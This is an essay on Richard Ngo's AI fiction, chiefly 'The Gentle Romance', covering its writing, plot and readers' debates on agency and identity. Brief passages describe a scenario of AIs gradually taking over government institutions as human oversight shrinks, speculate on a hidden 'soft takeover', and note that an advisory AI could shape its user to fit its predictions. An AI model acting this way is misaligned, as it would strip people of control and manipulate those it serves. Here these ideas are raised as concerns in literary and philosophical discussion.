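# Richard Ngo's Science Fiction about AI Futures, Including "The Gentle Romance"

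## What Richard Ngo has written and why he chose fiction

Richard Ngo is an AI researcher and philosopher who has written science fiction since mid-2023. His stories are about people, and sometimes AIs, living through the arrival of machines more capable than any human. Twenty-two of them came out in December 2025 as the book *The Gentle Romance: Stories of AI and Humanity*. The title story, on which he has spent the most time, is about a lonely programmer who starts with an AI assistant in his glasses and ends, many years later, as part of a shared mind.

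Ngo worked in AI before he began writing fiction about it. He studied philosophy and computer science at Oxford and did graduate work at Cambridge. According to the Foresight Institute's short biography, *Richard Ngo*, he worked as a research engineer on the AGI Safety team at Google DeepMind and later joined the Governance team at OpenAI. There he held the unusual post of futurist and researched how to define and forecast AGI. He has since left OpenAI and works independently. He also created Alignment Fundamentals, a widely used introductory course on AI safety.

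Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what people want or what is good for them. These can differ, since an AI might do everything its owner asks and still leave them worse off. *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan (2022) about Ngo's report on the dangers of AGI, describes the problem as aligning superhuman systems with human intentions.

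Other terms describe technology that nobody has built. An upload is a mind copied from a brain and running on a computer. A copy of an upload can run alongside the original, and may later be deleted or merge its memories back into the original. A hivemind is many minds linked so closely that they think as one. A posthuman is a being that descends from a human mind but has changed far beyond present human limits. Much of the drama in the stories comes from how these changes affect a person's agency, meaning their ability to form their own aims and act on them.

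### Why fiction, and what kinds

In the note that introduces his stories online, Ngo gives a practical reason for writing fiction. It "forces concreteness" about the future and about how people or AIs would experience it. A story about AI assistants in office work has to show someone using a particular assistant that can do some things and not others, while an essay can simply say that assistants will change the work. Early in "The Gentle Romance", for instance, the programmer is annoyed because every app has its own AI. The one that helps him code cannot read his email, and the one in his space game has trouble understanding him when he talks fast. So he gives in and switches on the single assistant that has access to everything his glasses have ever recorded. These small annoyances give a private man a mundane, believable reason to hand over his data.

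He makes a similar argument outside fiction. In a 2026 discussion in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, he described a planned post listing wild capabilities, such as an AI that removes a mountain within a week or designs a tree that launches itself into space. He wants readers to work out how AI would build up to each one. He complains that people skip this step by appealing to recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will build better AI until it can do anything, and then stop being curious. A story about one man's gradual change responds to the same complaint at length, but works through the psychology rather than the engineering.

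Ngo sorts his fiction into three categories and recommends a starting point in each. His traditional short stories deal mostly with the human side of the future, and he suggests starting with "The Witness". His vignettes and fables explore an idea more directly, with less attempt to build a full world around it, and he suggests starting with "The Ants and the Grasshopper". His fable "The King and the Golem", about trust in people, tools and beliefs, won the $1,500 first prize in a contest that drew between 33 and 40 submissions, as the organisers report in *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners*.

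Ngo has his own name for the remaining category, "AI autofiction". Autofiction usually means a novelist's lightly disguised account of their own life. Ngo's version describes the life of a future AI from its point of view. He warns that these pieces assume more technical knowledge and recommends starting with "Succession".

### How he wrote "The Gentle Romance"

Ngo told readers online that he generally starts writing and sees what happens, without plotting the story in advance. He had a rough idea of where "The Gentle Romance" would end because he modeled it on "The Gentle Seduction", a short story by Marc Stiegler in which a woman accepts one small technological improvement after another. Ngo credits Stiegler's story at the end of the text, along with Richard Schwartz, a psychotherapist who treats the mind as a family of parts, and the AI researcher Nick Cammarata.

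Ngo had written most of "The Gentle Romance" by about the end of 2023. He sent the draft to friends, one of whom commented "like what?" in around 50 places where he had been too abstract or vague. Ngo called this extremely valuable but said it almost broke his will to finish. He took about a year to work through most of the comments. He then showed the story to a few more people, including an editor at Asimov Press, who edited it again, mainly toning down the overwrought parts. Asimov Press published it on 19 January 2025.

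The finished story is full of the kind of detail his friend had asked for. For example, children learn physics by launching rockets through simulated solar systems and chemistry by handling simulated atoms like Lego. A reader who knew most of Ngo's earlier work said this story felt more concrete than usual. Ngo was glad the effort showed, and explained that his brain does not think concretely by default.

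Ngo chose fiction because it is supposed to force concreteness, but his complete draft still had about 50 passages that were too vague for a friendly reader. Writing a story made his ideas only partly concrete, and the rest took a stubborn reader and a year of revision. Ngo expected the story to remain an outlier. He said at the time that he was moving away from fiction and would probably release his first drafts of half a dozen other stories without much polish. After that, he would write only what felt easiest or most exciting, which tends to be his most abstract work.

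### The collection and what has followed

On 10 November 2025, Ngo announced in *Book Announcement* (2025) that he was about to publish his first collection, addressing readers who might have thought he had given up on fiction. Encour Press published *The Gentle Romance* (2025) as a 224-page paperback, with a listed publication date of 12 December. Most of the 22 stories are revisions of work he had already posted online.

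Ngo wrote three new stories for the book and counts them among his favourites. In "Lentando", inspired by Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, the heroine is a consultant whose copies, all due for deletion, struggle to hold the world together. "The Biggest Short" follows two traders who make a fortune buying and selling reputations. "Kuhn's Ladder" is set in a simulated utopia with glitches that nobody can explain.

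In *Book Announcement*, Ngo describes the collection's common theme as the struggle to hold on to one's identity while technology changes everything around it, and he says many of us face the same struggle in our own lives. In *Dreamers and Doomers*, an April 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he told Steve Hsu and Hsu's colleagues that identity is a question in both the book and his research, and that nobody yet knows, on a technical level, what an identity is. This leaves a large question open in stories where people copy themselves and merge. When a character feels sure of having survived some change, Ngo has no theory that proves the character right.

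In the announcement, Ngo wrote that static text will soon no longer be the best way to tell stories and that he wants to find out what format will replace it, though he did not describe one. He also promised a few more stories in the ordinary format, including his most ambitious so far.

The book's three new pieces had not appeared in his newsletter, *Narrative Ark*, half a year later. In late May 2026, Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter still listed the book announcement as the latest issue. The last story before it was "Trojan Sky", from about March 2025, in which children memorise rules for surviving among things called jabberjays and screensnakes. The three new pieces are therefore his most recent fiction up to that point.

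### How far the stories are forecasts

Ngo used to forecast AGI for a living, so readers might reasonably ask whether he expects the events in his stories to happen. He described "The Gentle Romance" to newsletter subscribers as a story about living through "the transition to utopia", starting in the near future, which someone could easily take for a prediction.

One reader who wanted to know what kind of alignment or laws could lead to such a utopia found a tweet by someone who claimed to have just interviewed Ngo and asked him about the ways his stories seem unrealistic. According to the tweet, Ngo was not attached to the stories, and he did not say that their ideas would come true or that they should make anyone worry less about AGI. This evidence is second-hand, since the reader was quoting a stranger's summary of an interview that had not yet come out. The reader did not name the interviewer,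 but it may have been Daniel Faggella, who calls the stories "exploratory fiction writing" in his show notes for *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*.

Ngo's own remarks in the Manifold interview support the same conclusion and are stronger evidence for it. In many of the stories, he said, he tries to extrapolate legal systems, economic systems and individual psychology into a world where some groups are far more intelligent than others. For one post-apocalyptic story, he tried to devise the closest thing to zombies that could physically exist. His standard there is whether something could happen, regardless of how likely it is. He is wary of estimating likelihood even outside fiction. He told Hsu that he expects the world to become very strange, that this could go well or badly, and that it is very hard to give a probability.

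When asked what the future looks like to him, Ngo described layers. Far from Earth there might be minds that we would not recognise as minds, while Earth stays closer to normal and the Amish there go on living as the Amish. He thinks a good future should have this shape, so that everyone can keep the culture and technology that suit them. "The Gentle Romance" has a similar background, in which billions of people keep their bodies or upload and remain individuals while the main character joins a hivemind. The story therefore resembles the future Ngo would like, which makes it weaker evidence about the future he expects.

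In the same conversation he agreed that much worse outcomes, including the death of all or most humans, are plausible. When the interviewers asked for a plausible disaster, he described one that resembles his best-case story only in its gradual pace. Political conflict inside the United States or China leads people in government to hand more and more of its work to AIs. Human oversight shrinks and the AIs consolidate their hold on important institutions, perhaps without any single moment at which humanity loses control.

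Ngo's forecasts are shorter and plainer than his fiction. In the 2026 forum discussion he predicted that, unless there is an extensive pause, superintelligence will not arrive within the next eight years, though change will be so fast that it will feel as if the people who expected it early were right. Other participants disagreed strongly. "The Gentle Romance" gives no dates, so it does not depend on whether this forecast is correct. Another reason not to score the stories as predictions is that each detail that makes a future easier to picture is also one more thing that could turn out differently, and Ngo spent a year adding details. *The Gentle Romance Book Review* likewise treats the collection as a range of possibilities, mostly realistic and some allegorical.

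Ngo's future scenarios may become more like his forecasts. In the same exchange, another participant sketched a future that turns wild before anyone has built superintelligence. Ngo replied that he didn't know whether that version was plausible, but that reading it made him want to write some similar ones that are, after he finished a few other things.

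## How "The Gentle Romance" takes a man from an AI assistant to a shared mind

At the start of "The Gentle Romance", the unnamed hero has a good salary and bare walls. He plays a space colonisation game on his commute because as a teenager he dreamed of escaping to another planet. By the end, he is ready to leave for the stars as a member of a group mind. In between, Ngo gives him a series of improvements, most of which solve a problem that the previous one exposed.

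### The argument at the start

For months the man leaves his glasses' built-in assistant switched off because he hates the thought of an AI watching and judging him the way people do. Once he gives in, he talks to it every day, and conversations with humans start to feel stressful by comparison. He has given it everything his glasses ever recorded, and his only apparent safeguard is that he can switch it off again.

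The assistant's optimism annoys him. He objects that hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty, and it replies that poverty will be gone within a few decades. He answers that he has money and healthcare, and that many people who do are "just killing time until they die". The assistant predicts that a richer society will put more effort into curing loneliness, and that by the time people settle other solar systems, they will live in virtual worlds and no longer identify with their bodies. It also predicts that he will become posthuman, in a form his present self would recognise.

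The man bets that posthumans will be disgusted by how primitive people once were. The assistant tells him, "You'll look back and love your current self." His throat clenches, then he laughs and accuses it of making things up, and it tells him to wait and see.

Ngo never returns to extreme poverty, the other half of the argument. He follows one well-paid man to explore whether a comfortable life can become a worthwhile one.

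### Messages in pictures and advice in his own voice

The man next moves from text to images, after an embarrassing meeting with a college friend he once had a crush on. He has the assistant feed him witty lines, but she tops each one instantly. Her glasses show her abstract colours and shapes instead of words. He asks whether these could hide subliminal messages, gets no answer, and tries them at home anyway. After a dizzy month, he rarely needs text except for precise facts. Half a dozen images can give him a whole story, including its tension and release.

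The man can no longer read the AI's messages word by word and question them, but he can now follow the emotions on people's faces and recall his last conversation with each friend. He starts going out with his teammates and joins a book club.

At work, AI already writes most of his code, and the delays come from people. Teams haggle over priorities, and misunderstandings about what the code does spread through the company.

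He now takes in more than he has time to think about, so he finds a service that tells him what he would conclude after longer reflection. It studies the history from his glasses. Whenever he solves a problem, it also asks him what summary would have been most useful to an earlier version of himself. Once it has enough answers, it can predict them, at first a few minutes ahead, when he is choosing where to eat. Later it can tell him what he will wish he had spent the day working on. He calls it his meta-self.

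The meta-self talks in his own voice, and at first he finds it arrogant. He often calls himself an idiot after a slow piece of work, and hearing the meta-self repeat the insult is jarring. For a few days he deliberately records only calm, gentle messages. The model adjusts, and its kinder voice helps him be kind too.

He has more direct control over this AI than over any other in the story, because he changes what it learns from and hears the result. But because it both predicts and advises him, it can also become more accurate by making him more like its predictions, and he has no obvious way to notice if that happens.

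He soon delegates much of his work to his meta-self. It meets with his colleagues' meta-selves, and they often settle decisions without him. It also warns him when he is being rude and works out with his friends' meta-selves how to defuse quarrels. Eventually it feels like just another part of his mind.

### Fears and drives that he can talk to

Even so, the meta-self sometimes rambles about things he doesn't understand, and some of its phrasing makes him suspect an alien mind underneath. He responds by giving the meta-self more access to his thoughts, buying a machine that reads them by ultrasound and installing it at his desk.

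The model now works directly from his brain activity and picks up thoughts at the edge of his awareness. His drives to be respected, to be good and to be desired each get a separate voice, and he talks to them regularly. A graph shows which parts of his mind are active, so he learns to recognise shame, for example, as a tightening in his chest. Childlike parts surface too, some joyful and some terrified of making an irrevocable mistake. He has never been good with children, so the meta-self shows him how to approach these parts gently and wait when they recoil.

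His first date with Elena, a newcomer to the book club, shows how this works. He asks her out after his meta-self prompts him, and the evening goes well. At home he turns on the scanner, and the meta-self draws his attention to a sense of danger underneath his happiness. He traces it to a girl who called him a creep in high school and a woman who left him waiting in a crowded restaurant. He decides for himself that he is more resilient now, and he calls Elena the next day.

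By this stage he has given the system thoughts he never spoke and some he did not know he had. Ngo does not mention any limit on who else might see them.

### Copies, an implant and the end of the body

Within a few years, a portable headset can track individual neurons and model his entire brain. He used to need an AI to guess his thoughts, but now he can run copies of parts of his own mind in the cloud. AIs now code better than he does, so he spends his working days talking to users while the copies study everything else that comes in. He wonders whether the copies know what is happening to them and whether they fear being shut down. He would feel better if he could at least keep their memories, but the headset can only read his brain, not write to it.

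A surgical implant can also write to his brain. This step involves more caution than any other. He spends weeks deciding whether to get one, and built-in safeguards force him to double- and triple-check every edit to his memory. Afterwards he remembers his copies' lives, takes part in several virtual worlds at once and goes on thinking while his body sleeps. He watches his wedding to Elena from a thousand angles.

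Over the next decade the meta-self grows to fill hundreds of GPUs, the chips that run AI, and his brain becomes a small, slow part of it. He moves more and more of his thinking out of his head until he feels more alive when his body is asleep. A few months later he and Elena lie side by side in a hospital, holding hands, while their bodies "drift into a final sleep", a change he barely notices.

They make this choice together, but this time Ngo doesn't mention weeks of doubt or a way back. The last step looks small because so much of the man's mind already runs on machines, but it is the only step that ends a life in the ordinary medical sense.

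### A merger, three children and a hivemind

While they still had bodies, the couple practised being open with each other. He was ashamed to let Elena see how lost he had been before he met her, and she feared he would leave if he knew how much she dreaded abandonment. Working through his shame and her fear built trust. Without bodies, each can reach almost all of the other's memories, skills and emotions, and after a few months they no longer want even the little separation that remains.

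The man and Elena invite their friends to a second wedding, where they join their minds as tightly as the two halves of one brain. Both consent in public, although a feedback loop of love "overwhelms" them during the ceremony. Ngo stays with the man's point of view throughout, so the reader never sees Elena weigh the decision alone. After the ceremony, the couple are a single character, called "ze".

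After subjective lifetimes of custom-made games and art, ze wants children. Ze traces zir mind back to two infancies, looks at the many ways of combining them and picks three. The children constantly copy and rejoin themselves, so they grow up fast. They play in four dimensions, so theorems that the best human mathematicians struggled with seem obvious to them. They have tended their inner lives since infancy and have never been in conflict with themselves. Soon they spend most of their time in places too alien for zir to understand, and ze goes looking for old friends.

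Some of those friends now think together as a hivemind, though each keeps an individual identity. Ze hesitates to join because the parts of zir that want to be exceptional see it as a surrender to conformity. Ze then decides that ze only ever wanted to be special enough to belong somewhere, and gradually spends more time in the hivemind. As after the first date, ze considers a doubt and then it fades. Ze may have correctly understood zir wish to be exceptional, or may have talked zirself out of it.

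A call then goes out for volunteers to copy themselves and settle the stars. Each colony will have a billion minds and work almost as one organism. Ze argues for going, out of nostalgia for the old dream, but the hivemind cannot agree. For the first time in its history, it temporarily splits so that each original member can decide alone. This is a stronger safeguard than any checkbox on an implant, because it shows that the individuals still exist and can be asked. The split even undoes the couple's merger, so the man is "he" again and separate from Elena.

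He finds the solitude strange and wonders how he bore it for so many years. He chooses immediately and is sure Elena will agree. Then he looks back at the cynical young man he used to be and thinks, "I love you," proving the assistant right.

Ngo prepares for this moment with the story's epigraph, in which Walt Whitman thinks fondly of the people who will cross on the ferry years after him. The man directs the same affection back in time. The AIs helped him do this by spending years teaching him to be gentle with the frightened, younger parts of himself, which now include the young man who laughed at the assistant.

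### Peace within a mind and between minds

The order of events suggests that flourishing starts inside one person. The man makes close friends only as his inner conflicts ease, and he can merge with Elena because both have learned to face their fears. Ngo uses the image of roots for both stages. The parts of the man's mind are like plants whose roots have trapped each other in "a coercive mess", and later his mind and Elena's intertwine "like the roots of two trees". The difference between the two comes from patient care, most of which AI supplies. Ngo has told readers that he meant to show AI providing the skill that such closeness requires.

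Ngo's non-fiction contains a similar idea. He wants a scale-free theory of agency, in which the same principles would help explain a mind, a company and a country. He thinks that active inference, a theory of how minds use predictions to perceive and act, lacks a good account of goals that compete inside a single agent. Researchers can already describe separate agents bargaining or playing games. The biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn will develop strategies for avoiding or winning such conflicts. He believes this happens in human minds, and that economics, sociology and politics can therefore inform technical work on alignment, and vice versa.

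The man's conflicting drives, the couple's fears and the hivemind's debate look like the same problem at three scales, though this comparison is an interpretation. Ngo mentions no theory of agency in his acknowledgements for the story. He comes closest to making the link on the Manifold podcast, where he remarks that identity is a question in both his fiction and his research.

The story is also more hopeful than Ngo's theory, which suggests that goals will learn to win. None of the man's drives lies to him or schemes against the others, and each calms down once he listens. A critic of the scale-free approach argued that ants in a colony cooperate because natural selection acts on them together, but that this doesn't explain how millions of humans can build a country that starts a space program. The same difficulty applies to the hivemind, because Ngo's colonies need a billion minds to cooperate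 far more closely than the citizens of a country do.

### The story behind it: Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction"

Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" appeared in the April 1989 issue of the science fiction magazine *Analog* and became the title story of his 1990 collection. The collection's publisher describes technology as a "gentle seducer" that eases people from life on Earth to mastery of the universe.

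The story opens near Mount Rainier with a couple who have little in common. One of the opening lines, quoted by JumpCrisscross in *The Gentle Seduction*, is "He worked with computers; she worked with trees." She is 25 and thinks of herself as normal, while Jack is almost 33 and very clever. Readers in a discussion on frontpage recall that she doesn't want to be immortal at first but later expands her mind enough to communicate with aliens. In between, she encounters headbands, microscopic robots, rejuvenation and immortality. According to Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, each new technology worries her until she tries it, and then "it just didn't seem to matter".

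Ngo keeps Stiegler's small steps but changes the person who takes them. Stiegler's heroine loves the natural world and has to be won over to the technology, whereas Ngo's hero is unhappy from the start, so almost every improvement also works as therapy. His worry about subliminal messages simply fades, as her worries do, but he examines his later doubts. He gets his improvements from suppliers who never appear, whereas one reader of both stories remembers the heroine's as gifts from a thoughtful man who loved her.

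### What has to go right in the background

Those suppliers would need to be very trustworthy. Ngo assumes that alignment has succeeded, in the demanding sense that the AIs do what is good for the man as well as what he asks. The assistant knows all his secrets and never uses them to sell him anything. The meta-self could keep him dependent and lonely, but it sends him out to make friends. Nobody hacks his implant or switches off the computers he lives on. The story shows what successful alignment might feel like to one person, but Ngo does not describe the research, laws or companies that made it possible.

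The story is just as vague about the economy. The man keeps a job talking to users long after AIs have overtaken him at coding, even though the AIs understand people extremely well. Billions of others keep their bodies or remain individuals after uploading, but Ngo describes them in one sentence, then says that more and more of them are joining hiveminds. He does not say what power they have over their future, or whether staying out of the hiveminds gets harder as the hiveminds grow.

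The AIs last appear making games and artworks for the merged couple. No AIs take part when the hivemind debates whether to settle the stars, and Ngo does not explain what happened to them.

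## Do the characters survive, and do they choose freely?

On LessWrong, readers of "The Gentle Romance" argued over whether Ngo had written a love story or a horror story. They disagreed mainly about whether the man still makes his own choices once he has a meta-self, and whether he and Elena are still alive at the end. The thread is useful for its arguments, but the commenters were self-selected, so it can't be used to judge how common each view is among readers.

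### The puppet and the earring

One reader found the early part of the story dystopian because the man sounded like a puppet gradually losing the ability to have his own thoughts and conversations. The reader admitted that Ngo doesn't write this loss into the story, but it seemed inevitable for someone who asks an AI for help whenever he struggles. This reminded the reader of "The Whispering Earring", a parable that the blogger Scott Alexander posted in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012).

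The earring is a magical jewel that whispers advice. It tells each new wearer that they would be better off without it. If they keep it on, it never repeats this warning and advises whatever will make them happiest. Nobody on record has regretted obeying it. It begins with major decisions, such as whether to become a soldier, and moves on to bedtimes and breakfast. Then it switches to its own language of hisses and clicks for individual muscle movements, which the wearer learns to obey by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex has wasted away, while the parts of the brain that handle reflexes have swollen.

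According to the essay *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring*, most people take the moral of the earring story to be that a helpful machine can make you richer and happier while leaving less and less of you. Ngo's story is similar in some ways. He describes the meta-self as the man's "own voice whispering in his ear", and the picture messages, like the earring's hisses and clicks, seem alien at first but become natural with practice. But the earring starts with advice about careers and works down to individual muscles, until the wearer has nothing left to decide, while the meta-self starts with where to eat and works up to how the man will wish he had spent his day.

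A commenter on Alexander's post, pktechgirl, asked whether the earring helps its wearer learn faster or caps abilities they would otherwise have developed, in which case they should take it off. The man in Ngo's story seems to grow kinder and more confident, but Ngo never shows him trying to manage without his devices, so readers can't tell how much of the change is his own.

A defender of the story replied that the characters can reflect on what is good for them before each step, and that they face only mild pressure. They may want to keep up with their neighbours, but the man's boss never hints that he must upgrade or lose his job.

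This describes the decision about the implant well, which the man considers for weeks, but it fits the earlier steps less well. Nobody threatens him, but he learns the picture language and then adopts the meta-self because he is struggling to keep up. By the time he considers the implant, the meta-self has become part of how he thinks. Weeks of reflection protect him less if they already depend on the technology he is deciding whether to extend.

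The reader who raised the puppet objection wasn't sure that such dependence is bad in itself, and thought the earring might be sinister only because its goals are. Other readers worried more about who controls the software. One would be halfway comfortable only if it ran offline and never reported to its maker, and probably not even then. Another wanted to preserve their mind as they relied on the tools more. They were already building private tools to record keystrokes and speech for use with language models, as well as training in observing one's own thinking. They expected the bad versions of everything in the story to be the default, and feared that private versions would be clumsier, like the privacy-minded Facebook clones that nobody uses.

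Another exchange was about where harmful dependence begins. One reader accepted calculating tools and books but objected to language models, which can form meaningful sentences from the knowledge of all humanity. The reader argued that anyone who consults one about a decision is no longer fully human with respect to that decision, even if they make the final choice themselves. The reader had just consulted ChatGPT about the paragraph making this argument, and accepted that the argument applied to them too.

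Someone replied that search engines also use statistics to select from the world's knowledge, and that books already let long-dead people influence our decisions. They saw a smooth curve that steepens over time, with no special point where language models begin. The curve is more convincing than the sharp line, but it doesn't make the man's dependence harmless, because small changes can still lead someone to a situation they would have refused if offered it all at once.

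### Whether the man dies in the hospital

Some readers see the hospital scene as a death. One called it horrible that the couple had moved so much of themselves into their technology that they were "powerless to do anything but die". This reader thought that, at best, copies of them went on, and that the copies might be the couple "qualitatively" but not "quantitatively". Philosophers usually call this the distinction between qualitative and numerical identity. If you lose one of two identical coins, you have still lost a coin, even though you have the other.

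The story's defender answered that a pattern makes someone the same person. If people slowly add AI tools to themselves, the pattern still counts as them even when it begins to run on silicon. The defender also thought it important that the man gathers his copies' memories into one central mind.

Both sides drew on the ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about gradual change. The Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing each plank as it rotted, until none of the original wood remained. It seems natural to call it the same ship, since it kept its shape and history. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by supposing that someone had saved the old planks and put them back together, so that two ships have a claim to be the original.

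One critic argued that Ngo had misused the puzzle. If you take a ship apart piece by piece and build a house from the planks, you no longer have a ship. The critic thought this kind of change began when the man stopped using his biological mind and let AI make his decisions. The objection works even against people who think material doesn't matter, because the critic disputes that the pattern survived. A defender could answer that a child's mind also changes enormously by adulthood, and we don't usually say that the child has died.

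The man's change also differs from the ship's. A larger system grows alongside his brain, learns from it and takes over most of the thinking, rather than replacing his neurons one at a time. Then the brain dies. If the hospital had cut the connection but kept his body alive, a slow, bewildered man might have woken up beside Elena with a strong claim to be her husband, while the mind on the computers made the same claim. Ngo avoids Hobbes's problem by having the body die at the moment of transition.

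The man "barely feels the transition", but this doesn't show that he survives, because a perfect copy would also remember lying down next to Elena and noticing very little. The slow approach does give him more continuity than a sudden scan would, since his brain and the machines share memories and think together for years. This is good evidence that he survives if a person is a pattern of memory and thought. But if a person is a particular living brain, he dies, and the slow preparation only makes the loss harder to notice.

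The man's unease about shutting down his copies suggests a rough standard, that a mind isn't wholly lost if its memories persist. By this standard he loses little in the hospital, since his memories persist. But he arrived at the standard while looking for a way to feel less guilty, which gives little reason to think it is true.

One of Alexander's readers, ari_rahikkala, thought the wasted brains made the earring obviously evil, and imagined a device that would be even harder to object to: glasses with a dial that makes good choices more attractive. At a low setting, the wearer's favourite junk food tastes slightly stale. At a higher setting, salad tastes amazing and people pitching bad career moves have annoying voices. The wearer controls the dial, and every decision still feels like their own. Ngo's story is closer to these glasses than to the earring, because nothing in it corresponds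 to the priests' discovery of the wasted brains.

### When a prediction becomes a person

Another of Alexander's commenters, cousin_it, compared the earring to a jewel in stories by the science fiction writer Greg Egan. Everyone in those stories receives the jewel at 18. It learns to predict the brain's responses without looking inside, and once its predictions are indistinguishable from perfect, surgeons can remove the brain.

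The meta-self starts out much the same way, but the man isn't satisfied with a good outward match. When he buys the brain scanner, he seems to want the inside to match too.

*Contra The Usual Interpretation* sets a lower bar for survival. It argues that a machine that can reproduce someone's behaviour, memories, goals and values must contain a very accurate model of them, and that such a model is that person in most or all of the ways that matter. A reader on LessWrong objected that the earring shouldn't count as an upload of its wearer, because it pursues the wearer's goals with more effective decisions than the wearer would have made.

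The meta-self falls between these cases. Its advice is supposed to be what the man would decide himself, but he hasn't actually made the decision. If the prediction is slightly wrong, he can find out only by doing the thinking he used the service to avoid.

A machine that pursues someone's goals well may still not be that person. One of Scott Alexander's readers asked why it matters who lives the earring wearer's life, as long as someone does. Alexander asked in return whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that eats her brain, absorbs her goals and then lives roughly the same life, only better. Most of the value an outsider could measure would remain, but that gives her no selfish reason to swallow the worm.

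### Do entwined trees strangle each other?

In a comment on Ngo's image of the couple's minds as trees with intertwined roots, JenniferRM wondered which of the two had spiritually died in the process (*All of JenniferRM's Comments + Replies*).

JenniferRM argued that boundaries are healthy and that talk of symbiosis can hide the fact that one party is losing. JenniferRM grew up near the forests of northern California and described them as slow-moving murder systems, where trees choke their neighbours and have no property rights in water or sunlight. A fungus there has been killing oaks for decades, while bay trees tolerate it and benefit when their competitors die. JenniferRM couldn't tell whether Ngo favoured what happens to the couple, was deliberately provoking errors in his readers' thinking, or was just riffing.

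Ngo replied that he is a romantic, in the sense that he believes people can gain arbitrarily large amounts from symbiosis "if you're careful and skillful enough". He said that very few people are careful and skillful enough now, and that the story partly shows what it would look like for AI to provide most of the skill. He thinks trees strangle each other because they aren't intelligent or capable enough to cooperate productively, and that symbiosis doesn't have to work that way.

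This makes it fairly clear that Ngo means the merger to be good, but is less convincing as an answer about the trees. The bay trees do well when the oaks die, and a cleverer bay tree might just get better at killing oaks. Skill helps two parties find an arrangement that benefits both, but the stronger one also has to prefer that arrangement to taking everything. The couple prefer it because they love each other, but Ngo gives no comparable reason why the AIs that supply the skill should prefer it.

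The ending offers some evidence that neither partner has stifled the other, since the man becomes a separate person again when the hivemind splits. But Ngo shows only him, and the story ends before Elena can speak for herself.

Ngo has since begun researching cooperation. *The Case For Virtue Ethics In The Age of AGI*, a podcast interview from The Metagame, introduces him as an independent researcher on coalitions, virtue ethics and the foundations of cooperation. Its subtitle suggests that alignment might secretly be the same project as Internal Family Systems, Richard Schwartz's therapy that works with the parts of a person's mind.

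### Jobs, missing AIs and competition

Several readers doubted that the world around the couple could exist. One asked why the man still has a job, and whether alignment and the law together stop AIs from taking over society. Another thought that someone would soon connect the meta-self to the coding tools and hire out the result as labour, so that one person could do the work of a hundred. The man would then live through rapidly rising unemployment. Perhaps users prefer to talk to a human, but the text doesn't address any of this.

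The same reader who asked about the job wondered where the AIs have gone by the end. The man replaces his predictive AI with copies of parts of his own mind, which partly answers the question but doesn't explain what becomes of the AIs that write code or build game-worlds. A more hostile reader thought that the AIs never leave, because the story is really about an AI that replaces a man. An admirer of the story raised a milder version of this worry, suggesting that people may have aligned both AI and human society, or that only the AI may be aligned and there has been a "soft takeover" that nobody recognises.

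Another reader doubted that merged humans would be competitive or flexible enough in the long run. This reader thought AI would probably build its own civilisation and leave humanity behind unless something slowed or constrained its development. Ngo doesn't mention any such constraint. The man in his story gives up his brain partly because it is too slow, which strengthens the objection. If slow human parts are a handicap, minds without any human parts should have an advantage, and the story never explains why they don't use it.

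The reader also predicted that some hiveminds would destroy themselves from inside. More connections give ideas more room to spread, and the ideas would compete for limited computing power. A destructive one could tear a hivemind apart in milliseconds, as a virus bursts a cell. When someone asked whether very intelligent biological brains should have the same problem, the reader cited John Nash, Bobby Fischer, Georg Cantor and Kurt Gödel. Four troubled minds don't show that intelligence causes breakdown, but the risk to a hivemind doesn't depend on them. Ngo's hivemind splits only when its members disagree, so it has no visible defence against a harmful idea that they all find attractive.

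### Why some readers still found it hopeful

A LessWrong moderator curated the story, selecting it for special attention on the site. The moderator considered it one of the best accounts of the good future people might expect if things go well, and found its gradual shift away from individual human identity at least plausible and coherent. But the moderator thought a worse future was much more likely, even if things go moderately well. The same events might happen but "subtly hollow out our humanity" without anyone noticing.

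Other readers wanted something to aim for. One, who had long studied psychology, found the story inspiring because its early steps seemed achievable soon. This reader thought an AI with unlimited patience might not need much more emotional intelligence than a person to help people with their fears. Another admired the man's tenderness towards his younger self and pointed out that anyone could try this now, without new technology. But one reader thought the story was both horrifyingly dystopian and implausibly optimistic, and found the combination more depressing than either would have been alone.

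The defender argued that even if the couple died, whatever replaced them seems to value many of the things that humans value and is good at making decisions together, whereas a future without any conscious minds would be far worse. The critic agreed that this was better than everyone dying, assuming that other humans were alive and empowered in the background, but still found the story horrifying.

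Three months after the story came out, Faggella interviewed Ngo for a series about which kinds of posthuman intelligence deserve to steer the future beyond humanity. Podm8 dates the interview to 25 April 2025. Its title, *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, refers to a range of good outcomes, which fits the layered future that Ngo later described on Manifold. A mind could deserve to steer the future without being the same person as anyone who came before it. Someone who thinks the man died in the hospital could therefore still welcome the hivemind as a successor, but would have to reject the assistant's promise that he would live to look back and love himself.

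## Other stories: copied minds, stronger AIs and the limits of cooperation

In "The Witness," AIs run almost everything, and what remains of humanity depends on an old treaty with them that is slowly failing. Ngo uses the treaty to explain why the AIs leave room for people, something he never explains in "The Gentle Romance."

### A lawyer who keeps waking up

The narrator, an ageing defence attorney, wakes up and finds a tall man in a dark suit at the door who says he is from the police. The attorney knows everyone in the local department and doesn't recognise him, so he decides to phone and check. The man snaps his fingers, and the attorney wakes up again with no memory of the visit.

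This time the visitor, Travis, gets inside. He makes a book hang in the air and gives the lawyer the strength to lift a table with one hand. Then he explains that the lawyer died a century ago, having signed up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Travis's colleagues have copied the lawyer's brain neuron by neuron and started the copy in a simulation of his house. The lawyer asks whether they also altered his mood to make him more trusting, and Travis deletes that version too.

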